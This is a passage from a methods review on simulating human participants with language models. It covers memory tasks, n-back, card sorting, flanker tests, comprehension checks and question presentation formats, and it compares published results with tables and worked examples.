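| Track who lives in which city (people tracked) | 6.8 | 8.8 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 4.6 | 7.1 | 7.9 |
| Find routes on a memorised map (out of 15) | 11.0 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 14.9 | 12.0 |
| Combine items by memorised rules (out of 15) | 12.6 | 15 | 14.8 | 13.0 | 14.7 | 14.7 | 13.1 |
| Order of events in a story (out of 10) | 8.0 | 9.8 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.7 | 9.5 | 9.3 |
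| Facts in a passage (out of 10) | 7.1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9.8 |
| Retell a story (similarity to the original, up to 1) | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 |

On the forward digit task, every model scored the maximum of 20 with the task prompt. With the two-sentence memory prompt, five models still scored 20, three others fell to between 12.6 and 19.4, and the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B fell too far, to below the human average.

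To compare whole distributions of scores instead of averages, Wang and colleagues rescaled the scores by the range possible on each task and calculated

similarity = 1 − ∫ |*F*ₕ(*t*) − *F*ₘ(*t*)| d*t*

where *F*ₕ(*t*) is the share of people scoring *t* or less and *F*ₘ(*t*) is the same share for the model's runs. Identical distributions give 1. With the task prompt, most models averaged about 0.6 over the ten tasks. Compared with that, the human prompt changed the average by between −0.002 and +0.035, depending on the model, and the memory prompt by between 0 and +0.133. Retelling a story was the only task on which asking for imitation helped many models substantially.

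Some of the changes had little to do with human-like forgetting. When the task was to track who lives where, Qwen3-Next-80B averaged 6.6 with the task prompt, close to the 6.8 for people, but 10.0 with the human prompt. On n-back, Llama 3.3 70B became more like people by making fewer mistakes. Its share of correct answers rose from 0.32 to 0.62 and then 0.70 as the instructions to imitate people became stronger.

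Wang and colleagues describe the models' memory under the task prompt as near-perfect on all ten tasks. That description doesn't fit the 0.32 or the n-back score of the non-reasoning Qwen3-30B, which was zero with all three prompts. A model that guessed between "same" and "different" would get some answers right, so the zeros suggest trouble with the instructions or the answer format.

Removing the material worked better than telling the model it was gone. In a fourth condition, the model read the material, saved up to four short notes, and then answered from the notes alone. This raised average similarity by 0.117 for GPT-5.4 and 0.252 for the standard version of Qwen3-8B. The models' errors still followed a different pattern from people's. When people got one digit wrong, they also got the next one wrong 71 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for models working from notes and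 56 per cent for models with the memory prompt.

### Valid answers and human-like answers

Wachowiak and colleagues allowed themselves to edit a prompt to get an answer in the right form, such as a whole number on the scale, but not to bring the answer closer to what people had said. They added "Only provide the score" to some prompts because a few models occasionally replied that they could not answer. The original GPT-3 was not trained to follow instructions and tended to respond to a question with more questions, so they ended its prompts with "I choose the score". Aher and colleagues had taken a similar approach when revising their prompts.

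The rule matters because trying more prompts can make the same model look closer to people. Suppose a researcher tries *K* prompts and keeps the one with the smallest gap between model and people. If the gaps are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 20 points, the smallest will average 20 / (*K* + 1) points. That is 10 points for one prompt, 5 for three and less than 1 for twenty, so after twenty attempts the same model appears to match people almost exactly.

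Under this rule, researchers can try other prompts, but the main result still comes from the original one, even if another matches the human data better. Wachowiak and colleagues, for example, also asked GPT-4 to think step by step, and reported that its average correlations with human ratings fell by 0.12 to 0.24.

However, form and content are not always easy to separate. The smaller Llama 2 model refused to judge behaviour in eight questions, including one about a scenario in which a security guard shoots an intruder. Wachowiak and colleagues replaced the missing answers with the model's median answer. A prompt that stopped the refusals would follow their rule, but it would also remove a real difference between the model and people, who did rate these scenarios. It is better to count the refusals under the original wording before changing the prompt to prevent them.

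A study that describes a model should not use the human answers to choose the prompt, because a human-like result may then reflect that choice rather than the model. A study that aims to predict how people will answer can use human data to improve the prompt, provided that the test uses different data. The researcher can tune the prompt on some experiments, fix it, and then test it once on others. Splitting the participants of a single experiment is a weaker check, because the prompt may fit those particular questions and fail on new ones.

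Tuning may not carry over from one task to another. Wang and colleagues put the full responses of five participants into GPT-5.4's prompt for the forward digit task and the repeated-words task. Examples from the same task made the model's scores more human-like than any of the three prompts had. Examples from the other task produced about the same scores as the task prompt, even though both tasks test short-term memory. The five participants came from the group of 50 that supplied the human baseline, so a strict test would have to exclude them from that baseline. If tuning works only with human data from the same task, researchers still need the data that the model was supposed to replace.

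Wang and colleagues also tried their methods on a new problem with 100 new participants, which is closer to how prediction should be tested. Each person read one version of a short invented biography and then answered questions from memory. The models were used to predict which of two documents people would remember better. With four notes, Llama 3 8B was right about 65 per cent of the time, compared with about 47 per cent with its own task prompt and 50 per cent for guessing. But the gains were not consistent across models, and Llama 3 8B was the best of those tested. Picking the best model after seeing the results inflates the score, as picking the best prompt does, so the 65 per cent result needs to be confirmed on another set of documents.

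## Whether the model understood the task

A model can do badly on a human test because it lacks the ability being measured, because it misunderstood the instructions as describing a different task, or because it began correctly and then lost track of the task. All three can produce the same total score, but only the first would justify a claim about ability.

One example is the n-back test, in which a respondent judges whether each letter matches the one *n* steps earlier. Suppose the task is 2-back and the letters are k, t, p, r, p, p. From the third letter on, the respondent names the letter two steps back and says whether it matches the current one. The table gives hypothetical answers from three models.

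| Letter shown | Correct answer | Model that misreads the task | Model that loses the task midway | Model that mixes up the letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | k, different | t, different | k, different | t, different |
| r | t, different | p, different | t, different | t, different |
| p | p, identical | r, different | r, different | t, different |
| p | r, different | p, identical | p, identical | p, identical |
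| Correct judgements | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Named letter was 2 back | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Named letter was 1 back | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

All three models get half of the judgements right. The letters they name suggest that one is doing 1-back perfectly and another switches from 2-back to 1-back halfway through. The third follows no consistent rule, which is what a memory problem would look like. Four letters are too few to establish any of this, but a real test has hundreds.

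### A human-like memory limit, or a different task

Gong, Wan and Wang (2023), in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, gave GPT-3.5 50 sequences of 24 letters at each of 1-, 2- and 3-back. They measured its sensitivity:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *H* is the share of matches that the model reported, *F* is the share of non-matches that it reported as matches, and *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A model that cannot tell matches from non-matches scores 0. Gong and colleagues had chosen a score of about 1 to mark the limit of working memory (the ability to hold and update information for a short time), and GPT-3.5 fell to that score at 3-back. Human performance also drops at 3-back, so they concluded that the model's limit was strikingly similar to people's.

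Their best evidence was that the decline persisted when they gave feedback after each letter or asked for step-by-step reasoning. But the basic prompt contained no worked example, and its instruction was to respond when a letter was "the same as the previous two letter(s) ago". That could mean the previous letter, or either of the previous two. The feedback version kept this wording. The reasoning version had clearer wording and sample answers, so unclear wording cannot fully explain the decline. However, in that version the model had to answer before it gave its reasoning.

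In *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, Hu and Lewis (2024) reused the letter sequences but had models name the letter they were comparing, as in the invented example. They could then score the named letters against any value of *n*, not just the one in the instructions. They also put a full demonstration sequence with correct answers before each test. They sorted the models into three tiers. The table shows how often models named the correct letter.

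| Tier | Models | 1-back | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2 72B | 100% | 81–99% | 84–93% |
| Middle | Gemma 2 27B, GPT-3.5 | 100% | 51–57% | 36–43% |
| Bottom | Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 1.5 14B and 32B | 100% | 9–15% | 8–22% |

Hu and Lewis tested which task the models had inferred by comparing the probabilities that one model from each tier gave to three sets of answers, correct for 1-, 2- and 3-back. Under 2-back instructions, Qwen 1.5 14B favoured the 1-back answers even after the demonstration. Gemma 2 27B favoured the 1-back answers with only the instructions, but the 2-back answers after the demonstration. Llama 3.1 70B favoured the 2-back answers with only the instructions.

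The order of the errors helps show whether a model misread the task or started correctly and then drifted. On the 2-back test, Qwen gave 1-back answers throughout. Gemma started with mostly 2-back answers, but about halfway through, 1-back answers became more common. Hu and Lewis then replaced the start of Gemma's record with 1-back answers. The more of these it contained, the more often Gemma gave 1-back answers for the rest of the sequence, so its own errors probably drove the drift. They describe GPT-3.5 as drifting in the same way, but the letter-by-letter results they present for the middle tier come from Gemma, and the evidence they show for GPT-3.5 is mainly a similar total score.

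Llama 3.1 70B could do the task at levels well beyond 3-back. Hu and Lewis also tested it after graded practice, with a demonstration of every level from 1-back up to the one being tested.

| Test | Correct judgements, without graded practice | Correct judgements, with graded practice | Correct letter named, without | Correct letter named, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-back | 83% | 90% | 75% | 80% |
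| 9-back | 78% | 90% | 66% | 80% |
| 10-back | 72% | 85% | 57% | 72% |

Only 8 of the 24 letters in each sequence are matches, so a model that always answered "different" would get 67 per cent of the judgements right. The model's 72 per cent at 10-back looks poor by comparison, but it also named the right letter 57 per cent of the time, far more often than it would by guessing among 20 consonants. It is harder to tell why practice helped, because the model saw ten demonstrations before the 10-back test instead of one, and the number of examples may have mattered more than their increasing difficulty.

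The models that Hu and Lewis tested all date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are out of date. Misreading the task may not explain all of the decline in smaller models, because some of it remains even when misreading is unlikely. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, tested 15 models of up to 14 billion parameters. The prompt included three solved sequences and always showed the correct answers to earlier letters, so a model's own mistakes could not affect its later answers. The instructed value of *n* fitted the answers best in 76 of 90 cases, and all the exceptions were small models at 4-back or above. Even so, median *d′* fell from 2.57 at 1-back to 0.91 at 4-back. At 2-back, the models typically reported a match for 79 per cent of letters that had appeared one or three steps earlier, but for only 4 per cent of other non-matches.

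Gong argues that the models find the right letter but that other letters interfere with the decision. When he partly erased the identity of those other letters inside the models, *d′* rose in 42 of 43 cases. This is good evidence that nearby letters cause the errors, but weaker evidence that the models understood the task, because a model that reported a match for any recently seen letter would make the same errors and improve for the same reason. Such a model's answers could also fit 2-back better than 1-back or 3-back if 2-back matches were more common than repeats at those distances.

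### Card sorting in words

De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) describe a software framework called CognitivEval in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*. They used it to give text versions of five psychological experiments to six open models, each with 30 variants of the prompt. The models did worse than people on two of the five, card sorting and the flanker test.

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a participant matches each card to one of four others by colour, shape or number of symbols. The participant has to work out the rule from being told "right" or "wrong", and then notice when it changes. Healthy adults sort about 77 per cent of cards correctly. In CognitivEval's version, a conversation of 102 cards, the models sorted between 27 and 44 per cent correctly and did not improve as they saw more cards under the same rule. De Langis and colleagues took this as a sign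 of low cognitive flexibility.

The prompts printed in their appendix suggest another possibility, because each gives three examples, one for each rule, and all three are consistent with always matching by shape. The example for number matches two yellow triangles to four green triangles, which is a match by shape. The example for colour matches two red circles to one red circle, which fits both colour and shape. Only one of the three wordings includes a warning that the rule may change.

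The faulty examples do not explain most of the gap. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026) used new prompts with correct examples and a warning about rule changes. Some of these prompts also told the models to keep their rule after "correct" and change it after "incorrect". The same six models, plus two that could see pictures of the cards, scored between 12 and 52 per cent. Pictures gave no clear advantage, so describing the cards in words is probably not the main problem either.

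The kind of error did change. In the earlier study, between 31 and 50 per cent of all answers followed the previous rule, the classic sign of inflexibility. With the new prompts, at most 10 per cent did, and most errors followed neither the previous rule nor the current one. If the two studies counted errors in the same way, the low accuracy is fairly robust, but the diagnosis of inflexibility depends on the prompt. A model that sorted every card by a single rule would also get about a third right, close to what most models scored with the basic new prompt.

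Stronger models do much better. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found that the best matched or exceeded the human range on card sorting in text, though the human group had only 11 members. The models could reason before answering, which de Langis and colleagues had not allowed in CognitivEval because people have to respond quickly. When de Langis and colleagues allowed reasoning in their later study, card sorting scores improved modestly at best, so reasoning alone probably doesn't explain the newer models' success.

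### Finding the centre letter

In the flanker test, people respond to the middle letter of a string and ignore the letters on either side. In CognitivEval's version, the answer is "A" if the middle letter is X or C, and "L" if it is B or V. The string XXCXX is easy because every letter corresponds to the same answer, while BBCBB is conflicting because the outer letters correspond to the wrong one. The models were nearly perfect on the easy strings but got only about 40 to 60 per cent of the conflicting ones right, compared with 93 to 96 per cent for people.

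De Langis and colleagues suggest that models may have trouble ignoring the outer letters, or may have difficulty with the concept of the centre. The second possibility deserves to be taken seriously, because a person sees the middle letter on a screen at a glance, while a model has to work out which of up to eleven letters is in the middle. The easy strings don't test whether a model can do this, because any letter in them gives the right answer. A better control would surround the C with letters that have no assigned answer, as in KKCKK. A model that fails on those strings has trouble finding the centre or applying the answer rule, since the outer letters don't call for a different answer.

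Two results from the 2026 study make it more plausible that the models had trouble identifying the middle letter. Reasoning raised accuracy on conflicting strings from 47 to 91 per cent in a Llama model, and from 64 to 98.5 per cent in a Qwen model. The models' written reasoning also included the idea that the "middle" letter might be the third in the sequence. Reasoning could also help a model ignore distractors, so the improvement alone does not show which explanation is right. The study's flanker prompt includes two examples with the answer "A", which could bias a model towards that answer. De Langis and colleagues did rule out one problem with adapting the task for models by checking that the models received each letter as a separate token.

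A different text version produced a much smaller gap. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 open models with arrows instead of letters, so the answer was left or right. Conflict raised the models' error rate by 12.5 percentage points and people's by 5.9, and the uncertainty around the difference included zero. The models differed from CognitivEval's, so the arrows may not fully explain the smaller gap. Still, CognitivEval's scores alone are a poor basis for saying that language models cannot ignore distractors. *CogBattery* found a far larger gap on the Stroop test, in which people name the ink colour of a word such as "red" printed in blue. But its version replaced the ink with a written colour label, which creates a separate problem in translating the test into text.

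### Comprehension checks and their limits

The easiest check is to ask the model a question about the task. Before a 2-back test, for example, a researcher can show it the letters k, t, p and ask which letter to compare with p. A wrong answer suggests that the model may have misunderstood the rule. Even if it answers correctly, it has only shown that it can apply the rule once. If the question stays in the conversation, it also serves as a worked example for the test, so it is safer to ask it in a separate session and report both results.

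A quiz can also test a skill that the task does not need. *Can Vision Replace Text in Working Memory?* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave models an n-back test on the position of an X in a grid and, as a check, asked them for the X's row and column. When the text grid grew from 3×3 to 7×7, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in giving the row and column fell from 80.5 to 55 per cent, yet its n-back performance generally improved. The n-back test requires a model only to judge whether two positions are the same, so excluding models that could not give coordinates would have been a mistake.

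In practice to criterion, which is closer to what people get, the model practises with feedback and starts the test only after reaching a set standard. Hu and Lewis required two correct practice rounds in a row within ten attempts. Qwen 1.5 14B never managed this, even with four-letter sequences that put little load on memory, which supports the view that it had misread the task. Llama 3.1 70B passed, but then named the right letter on only 62 per cent of 3-back trials, compared with 93 per cent after the ordinary demonstration. The practice format may have contributed to this. In the 2-back dialogue that Hu and Lewis print, the model receives all four letters at once and returns four answers, whereas in the test it receives one letter at a time. Passing therefore shows that the model understands a slightly different task, but not whether it will keep to it.

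Error-pattern scoring can detect both misreading and drift, because it uses the test answers themselves. For n-back, the researcher scores the answers against several values of *n*, first overall and then by position in the sequence. For card sorting, the researcher scores each choice against colour, shape and number. Haznitrama and colleagues also counted the errors models made after sorting three cards in a row correctly, when they had presumably found the rule. On the picture version, most errors by the weaker models came after that point, so those models had not simply misread the task.

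This method needs answers that reveal which rule the model used, and asking for them can change the test. When Hu and Lewis had models recite all the recent letters before each judgement, even the bottom tier improved greatly, but people would not have time to do that. Liang and colleagues avoided the problem by checking which value of *n* best matched the probabilities the models gave to "match" and "non-match". For the Qwen2.5 7B models, the best fit was 1-back, even when the instructions were for 2-back or 3-back. However, researchers can only test rules they have thought of, and a model that reports a match for any recently seen letter may pass as one that understood the instructions.

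## One prompt, separate prompts or a running conversation

Most experiments ask each person more than one question, so anyone converting an experiment for a model has to decide which questions share a conversation. *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025) describes software that can present the questions in three ways. In single-item presentation, the model gets each question in a new conversation. In sequential presentation, it gets one question per turn in a single conversation and can see the earlier questions and answers. In battery presentation, it gets all the questions in one prompt and answers them in one reply.

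### What the model can see

Suppose a survey asks people to rate from 0 to 100 how warmly they feel towards teachers, journalists and bankers, in that order. The table shows what the model has available at two points, apart from the general instructions.

| Presentation | While rating teachers | While rating bankers |
|---|---|---|
| Single-item | The question about teachers | The question about bankers |
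| Sequential | The question about teachers | All three questions, and its own ratings of teachers and journalists |
| Battery | All three questions | All three questions, and its own ratings of teachers and journalists |

By the last question, a model has the same information whether the questions came one at a time in a running conversation or all together in one prompt. It has less information for the earlier answers in a conversation, because only with the single prompt can it see, before rating anyone, that it will be asked to rate bankers.

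Researchers sometimes instruct a model to answer the questions in a battery independently. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) combines several questions in one prompt, counts each reply as one participant, and tells the model to "treat each scenario as completely separate from the other". The instruction may help, but it leaves the other scenarios in the prompt. Removing them requires a separate conversation for each scenario.

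### Which human design each one resembles

Each person goes through every condition in a within-subject design and only one in a between-subject design. Sequential presentation resembles a within-subject study that shows one question per screen. A battery is more like a printed page, where people can read ahead, although people, unlike the model, can also go back and change an answer. Single-item presentation corresponds to asking each person one question, which few human studies do.

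Prompting a model with one item at a time can depart from the design of a between-subject study. In one of the studies that Wachowiak and colleagues repeated, people judged a list of behaviours attributed either to a robot or to a human. Giving the model each behaviour in its own prompt kept the robot and human versions apart, as in the original, but left out the rest of the list. One session per condition, with all its behaviours included, would be a closer match. This was impractical with the models of the time because they often gave every item the same score when they had to answer all of them at once.

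A running conversation also gives the model an exact record of everything so far, which people lack. Haznitrama and colleagues dealt with this by having their human participants do the card-sorting task both with and without the full history of moves and feedback on the screen.

Some studies, for practical reasons, don't give the model the same sequence of rounds as people. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026), people completed three rounds in order, but the researchers treated each of the model's rounds as an independent sample. They wanted to keep the prompts short enough for small models and to stop an error in one round from affecting the next. As a result, the model's answers can't reflect any influence that earlier rounds had on people's answers.

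The presentation also affects the statistics. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) objects to questionnaires in transcript form because each response depends on the previous ones, so the responses are not independent. The same is true when a person fills in a questionnaire. Forty answers from one session should therefore be treated as data from one simulated participant, not forty.

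### How one question affects another

An earlier answer can pull the next one towards it or push it away. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured this in 22 open models with 3,600 pairs of yes/no questions, such as "Is chess a sport?" followed by "Is chess mainly a hobby?" He inserted either Yes or No as the model's own answer to the first question, then calculated

coupling = ℓ(second question | first answer Yes) − ℓ(second question | first answer No)

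where ℓ is the logarithm of the odds that the model answers Yes. A positive value means that the second answer follows the first. On average, changing the inserted answer moved the probability of a second Yes by between 6 and 22 percentage points in 21 of the models, and by 71 points in the tiny Qwen3-0.6B.

The direction of the coupling varied much more. It was positive for all the pairs in Qwen3-0.6B, 56 per cent in Gemma 2 9B and 19 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B. A negative coupling need not be a mistake, since someone who calls chess a sport has a reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby. But every model received the same kinds of question, so the content of the questions cannot explain why the models differ so much. The size of the effect may differ in real sessions, because the model would never have given some of the inserted answers.

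Seeing several items also lets a model rate them against each other. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models how it would feel to win or lose amounts from £0.20 to £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. They fitted the curve

strength of feeling = *β* × amount^*ρ*

to the ratings, separately for gains and losses. If *ρ* is 1, ten times the money produces ten times the feeling, and lower values mean that extra money adds less and less. They ran GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5 in all three presentations.

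| Presentation | *ρ* | Feeling about £10, compared with £1 |
|---|---|---|
| Single-item | 0.16–0.20 | 1.4 to 1.6 times as strong |
| Sequential | 0.34–0.56 | 2.2 to 3.6 times as strong |
| Battery | 0.87–0.98 | 7.4 to 9.5 times as strong |

Kimi rated gains more intensely than equal losses in separate prompts, but losses more intensely in the battery. In a second task about share prices, *ρ* rose across the three presentations in the same way.

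Marks and Vollberg point out that the battery also changes the form of the answer, from one number to a list, which could itself lead a model to spread out its ratings. The sequential version keeps the single-number format and still straightens the curve, so the format cannot be the whole explanation. It also best matches the human task, in which people rated one outcome at a time. The battery's exponents are close to 0.88, a standard estimate for people, but that estimate comes from choices between gambles, so the match does not show that the battery produces more human-like ratings of feelings.

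Other models show the effect too. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) compared asking questions separately with asking them together in GPT-5 and three other OpenAI models, and found significant differences on many of the criteria the models were rating.

Mistakes can also accumulate in a running conversation, because each wrong answer stays there as an example of how to respond. This is probably how Gemma drifted from one n-back task to another. Giving each item in a separate prompt prevents this, but the model then can't learn from earlier trials.

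A longer list of questions makes the purpose of a study easier to guess. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) found that the more personality questions GPT-4 received in one prompt, the more its answers described a socially desirable personality. Asking a single question but telling the model that it was taking a personality survey had about the same effect as asking five questions at once. This suggests that the model responded to signs of being assessed, not just to the prompt's length. People also present themselves favourably in surveys, so removing those signs from the prompt could make a comparison less fair if the human participants saw them.

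Finally, a battery makes the prompt longer, which may reduce the attention a model gives to each item, and small models may lose part of the text. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason to test separate prompts alongside a full 60-item personality questionnaire.

### Twenty-five budget choices

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether presentation affects how consistently a model chooses. In each of 25 rounds, the model divided 100 points between two accounts that converted points into payoffs at different rates, which changed between rounds. In the risk version, each account had a 50 per cent chance of being the only one to pay out. In the social version, one account belonged to the model and the other to a stranger.

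Four models completed 100 simulations of each version under each condition. In the main condition, which was sequential, they completed one round per turn. In the alternative, they received all 25 rounds in one prompt and had to make all 25 decisions at once. The instructions included an example, comprehension questions and an imaginary payment rule.

Wang and colleagues scored the choices with the critical cost efficiency index, which measures how close a set of choices comes to following one stable set of preferences. Suppose a person divides 100 points between two accounts in each of two rounds. Account X pays £2 per point and account Y pays £1, and the rates are swapped in the second round. Someone who puts 80 points in the lower-paying account each time gets £40 in X and £80 in Y, then £80 in X and £40 in Y. In each round, they could have had the other round's combination for only 80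 points. The choices contradict each other because the person turned down each combination when it required fewer points than the one they chose.

The index measures how far the budgets would have to shrink for such contradictions to disappear. Here the contradiction disappears at 80 points out of 100, so the index is 0.8. Choices with no contradictions score 1. A model that split its points evenly in every round would also score 1, so a high score does not mean the choices are wise or human-like.

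| | Risk: sequential | Risk: battery | Social: sequential | Social: battery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.968 | 0.756 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.994 | 0.889 |

In comparable human experiments, average scores range from 0.881 to 0.980 for risk and from 0.860 to 0.967 for the social version. On risk, Llama therefore falls from within the human range to below it when the only change is from 25 turns to one prompt. A researcher who had used only the battery would have reported that Llama is less consistent than people. (Compared with one particular human sample, instead of the range of published averages, Llama was already somewhat less consistent in the sequential condition.)

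Qwen's social score moves the opposite way relative to the human range. It is above that range in the sequential condition and inside it in the battery, so the less favourable presentation produces the apparent match.

The scores of GPT-4o and DeepSeek hardly changed. Their changes in the social version were statistically significant but, at 0.006 or less, too small to matter in practice. The models may still have chosen differently in the two conditions. For example, if GPT-4o had switched from an even split to putting everything in the better-paying account, its score would have stayed at 1.

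Wang and colleagues suggest that putting all the rounds in one prompt gives a model less support for reasoning through them in sequence. Their experiment does not test this explanation, and it has no condition that presents each round in a separate prompt. Some of the consistency in the sequential condition could come from the model copying the rule it followed in earlier rounds. Separate prompts would show how consistent its choices are when it has no earlier choices to copy.

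### Sixteen questions to simulated voters

Kreutner and colleagues compared all three presentations by simulating 7,530 respondents to the American National Election Studies, a survey of US voters. Each prompt described one respondent, and the model answered 16 questions about how warmly that person felt towards various groups, on a scale from 0 to 100. Ten models each answered the full set three times with each presentation, which produced 10.8 million answers.

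They used two measures of error. The mean absolute error is the average distance between each person's real answer and the model's answer for that person. The Wasserstein distance compares the distributions of real and model answers within a group defined by gender, race and ideology, regardless of who gave which answer. If the two sets of answers are the same size, it is the average distance between answers of the same rank when each set is sorted from lowest to highest.

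A model can improve on Wasserstein distance without improving on mean absolute error. In an invented example, four people give ratings of 20, 80, 20 and 80. A model that answers 50 for everyone scores 30 on both measures. A model that answers 30, 70, 70 and 30 has errors of 10, 10, 50 and 50, so its mean absolute error is still 30. Its Wasserstein distance is only 10, because that measure compares the sorted answers, and each of these is 10 points from its human counterpart. The second model reproduces the disagreement among these people better, but its predictions for individuals are no more accurate on average.

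The table gives both measures for six of the ten models. Lower values are better.

| Model | Individual error: single-item | Individual error: sequential | Individual error: battery | Group distance: single-item | Group distance: sequential | Group distance: battery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.9 | 18.2 | 17.7 | 14.7 | 14.2 | 13.6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 18.3 | 17.7 | 17.7 | 15.2 | 13.9 | 13.7 |
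| Gemma 3 27B | 18.0 | 17.6 | 17.9 | 15.2 | 14.0 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.9 | 21.0 | 20.9 | 14.1 | 13.6 | 12.9 |
| Phi-4-mini | 21.2 | 21.0 | 19.7 | 14.6 | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 19.9 | 21.0 | 21.9 | 16.4 | 16.5 | 17.6 |

Llama 3.3 70B's group distributions were about 8 per cent closer to the human ones with the battery than with single items, but its individual errors barely changed. Single items gave the largest group distance for eight of the ten models. Gemma 3 4B was an exception and did best with single items on both measures.

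The likely reason is the same as in the invented example: seeing other groups, or its own earlier ratings, can lead a model to spread its answers out, as Marks and Vollberg's models did with amounts of money. But the extra questions add no facts about the respondent, so they do little to help the model work out whose rating should be high or low. Kreutner and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

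The presentations also differ greatly in cost. With Llama 3.3 70B, the full run took about 1.6 hours as a battery, 3.4 hours as single items and 9.5 hours as a conversation. Suppose the instructions and description take *c* tokens, each question *q* tokens and each answer *a* tokens. The input for *N* questions is then roughly:

- Battery: *c* + *Nq*
- Single-item: *N*(*c* + *q*)
- Sequential: *N*(*c* + *q*) + (*q* + *a*)*N*(*N* − 1)/2

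The last term grows with the square of the number of questions, because every turn includes all the previous ones again.

### Why the recommendations differ

Kreutner and colleagues recommend the battery as the default for questionnaires with long descriptions of the respondent, as long as researchers check it on their own model and task. Wang and colleagues recommend the sequential version whenever one simulated participant answers several questions. Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B, so the choice of models does not explain the disagreement. The battery made that model's budget choices less consistent, but gave its best match to the distribution of voters' feelings.

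The two studies had different tasks and aims. Dividing points at changing exchange rates requires some arithmetic in every round, and a model can easily mix up the numbers from 25 rounds. Rating a social group requires no calculation, and the other groups provide a useful comparison. Wang and colleagues wanted a procedure like the one people go through, whereas Kreutner and colleagues wanted to reproduce survey answers at a reasonable cost. Neither result shows that one presentation is generally better.

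Further evidence favours grouping questions when the aim is prediction. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCBO*, predicted individual answers to four large surveys with models including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.7-Max. Each prompt contained some of the respondent's real answers to other questions. Grouping related questions lowered the mean absolute error in all 48 combinations of survey, model and number of real answers supplied, and cut prompt length by 58 per cent on average. Accuracy levelled off or fell slightly in very large groups, and it was lower with random groups than with related ones.

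Individual errors fell here, although they had barely changed in the voter study. One difference is that, for each question in a group, the model could draw on the real answers selected for the others, and those answers do contain facts about the respondent, so we can't attribute the improvement to the presentation alone.

### The order of the questions

When a model is asked several questions in one conversation, their order becomes part of the prompt. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) begins with a 1997 Gallup poll that asked whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest. Among people asked about Clinton first, 50 per cent said he was honest, compared with 57 per cent of those asked about Gore first. For Gore, the figure was 68 per cent when he came first and 60 per cent when he came second. If a model is asked only about Clinton,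 its answer should therefore be compared with the 50 per cent, because the people in the other group had just been asked about Gore.

Kang tested one small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, on 18 pairs of questions in both orders. He added each possible first answer to the conversation and read the token probabilities for the second question. Some order effects were large. In one pair, reversing the order changed the probability of a Yes to one of the questions by 99 percentage points.

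These effects look different from the human ones. The poll result moved by 7 or 8 points because a minority of people changed their answers. In 17 of the 18 pairs, most of the model's probabilities were above 99 per cent for one answer, so an order effect usually meant a switch from almost certain agreement to almost certain disagreement, or the reverse. When the model was asked to answer as a survey respondent, most of its probabilities were still this extreme in seven of eight pairs.

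In the poll, the share of people who gave different answers about the two politicians was nearly the same in both orders, at 22.1 per cent and 22.5 per cent, and other researchers have found a similar pattern across 72 datasets. The model's answers broke this pattern in 13 of the 18 pairs. Kang does not conclude that the model forms its judgements differently from people, partly because swapping the letters A and B between the answer options changed the verdict for 4 of the 13 pairs that used those letters.

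The system prompt can also change carry-over. Armstrong tested the same Qwen model and found a positive coupling in 12 per cent of pairs when the system prompt described a survey respondent, and in 81 per cent when it described a helpful assistant. A researcher therefore cannot use an order effect measured under one system prompt to correct results from another.

### Choosing a presentation

The choice should start from what each participant had in view.

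| What each participant did | Closest presentation |
|---|---|
| Answered one question | Single-item |
| Answered several questions, one screen at a time | Sequential |
| Answered several questions on one page | Battery |
| Went through one of several conditions | A separate session for each condition, with its questions in a sequence or a battery |

If everyone answered in the same order, the model should get that order too. If the order was random, each session needs its own random order.

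A study that describes a model by comparing it with people should take its main result from the presentation closest to what people saw, and use a second presentation to test whether the result depends on that choice. Sometimes it doesn't. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026), separate prompts and a running conversation led to the same broad conclusions about who should get a kidney. In long tasks, people partly remember earlier trials, and no presentation reproduces this. It is therefore worth running both single items, which give the model no memory of earlier trials, and a sequence, which gives it a complete record. If the model differs from people in the same direction both times, the difference is unlikely to come from how much of the session the model has access to.

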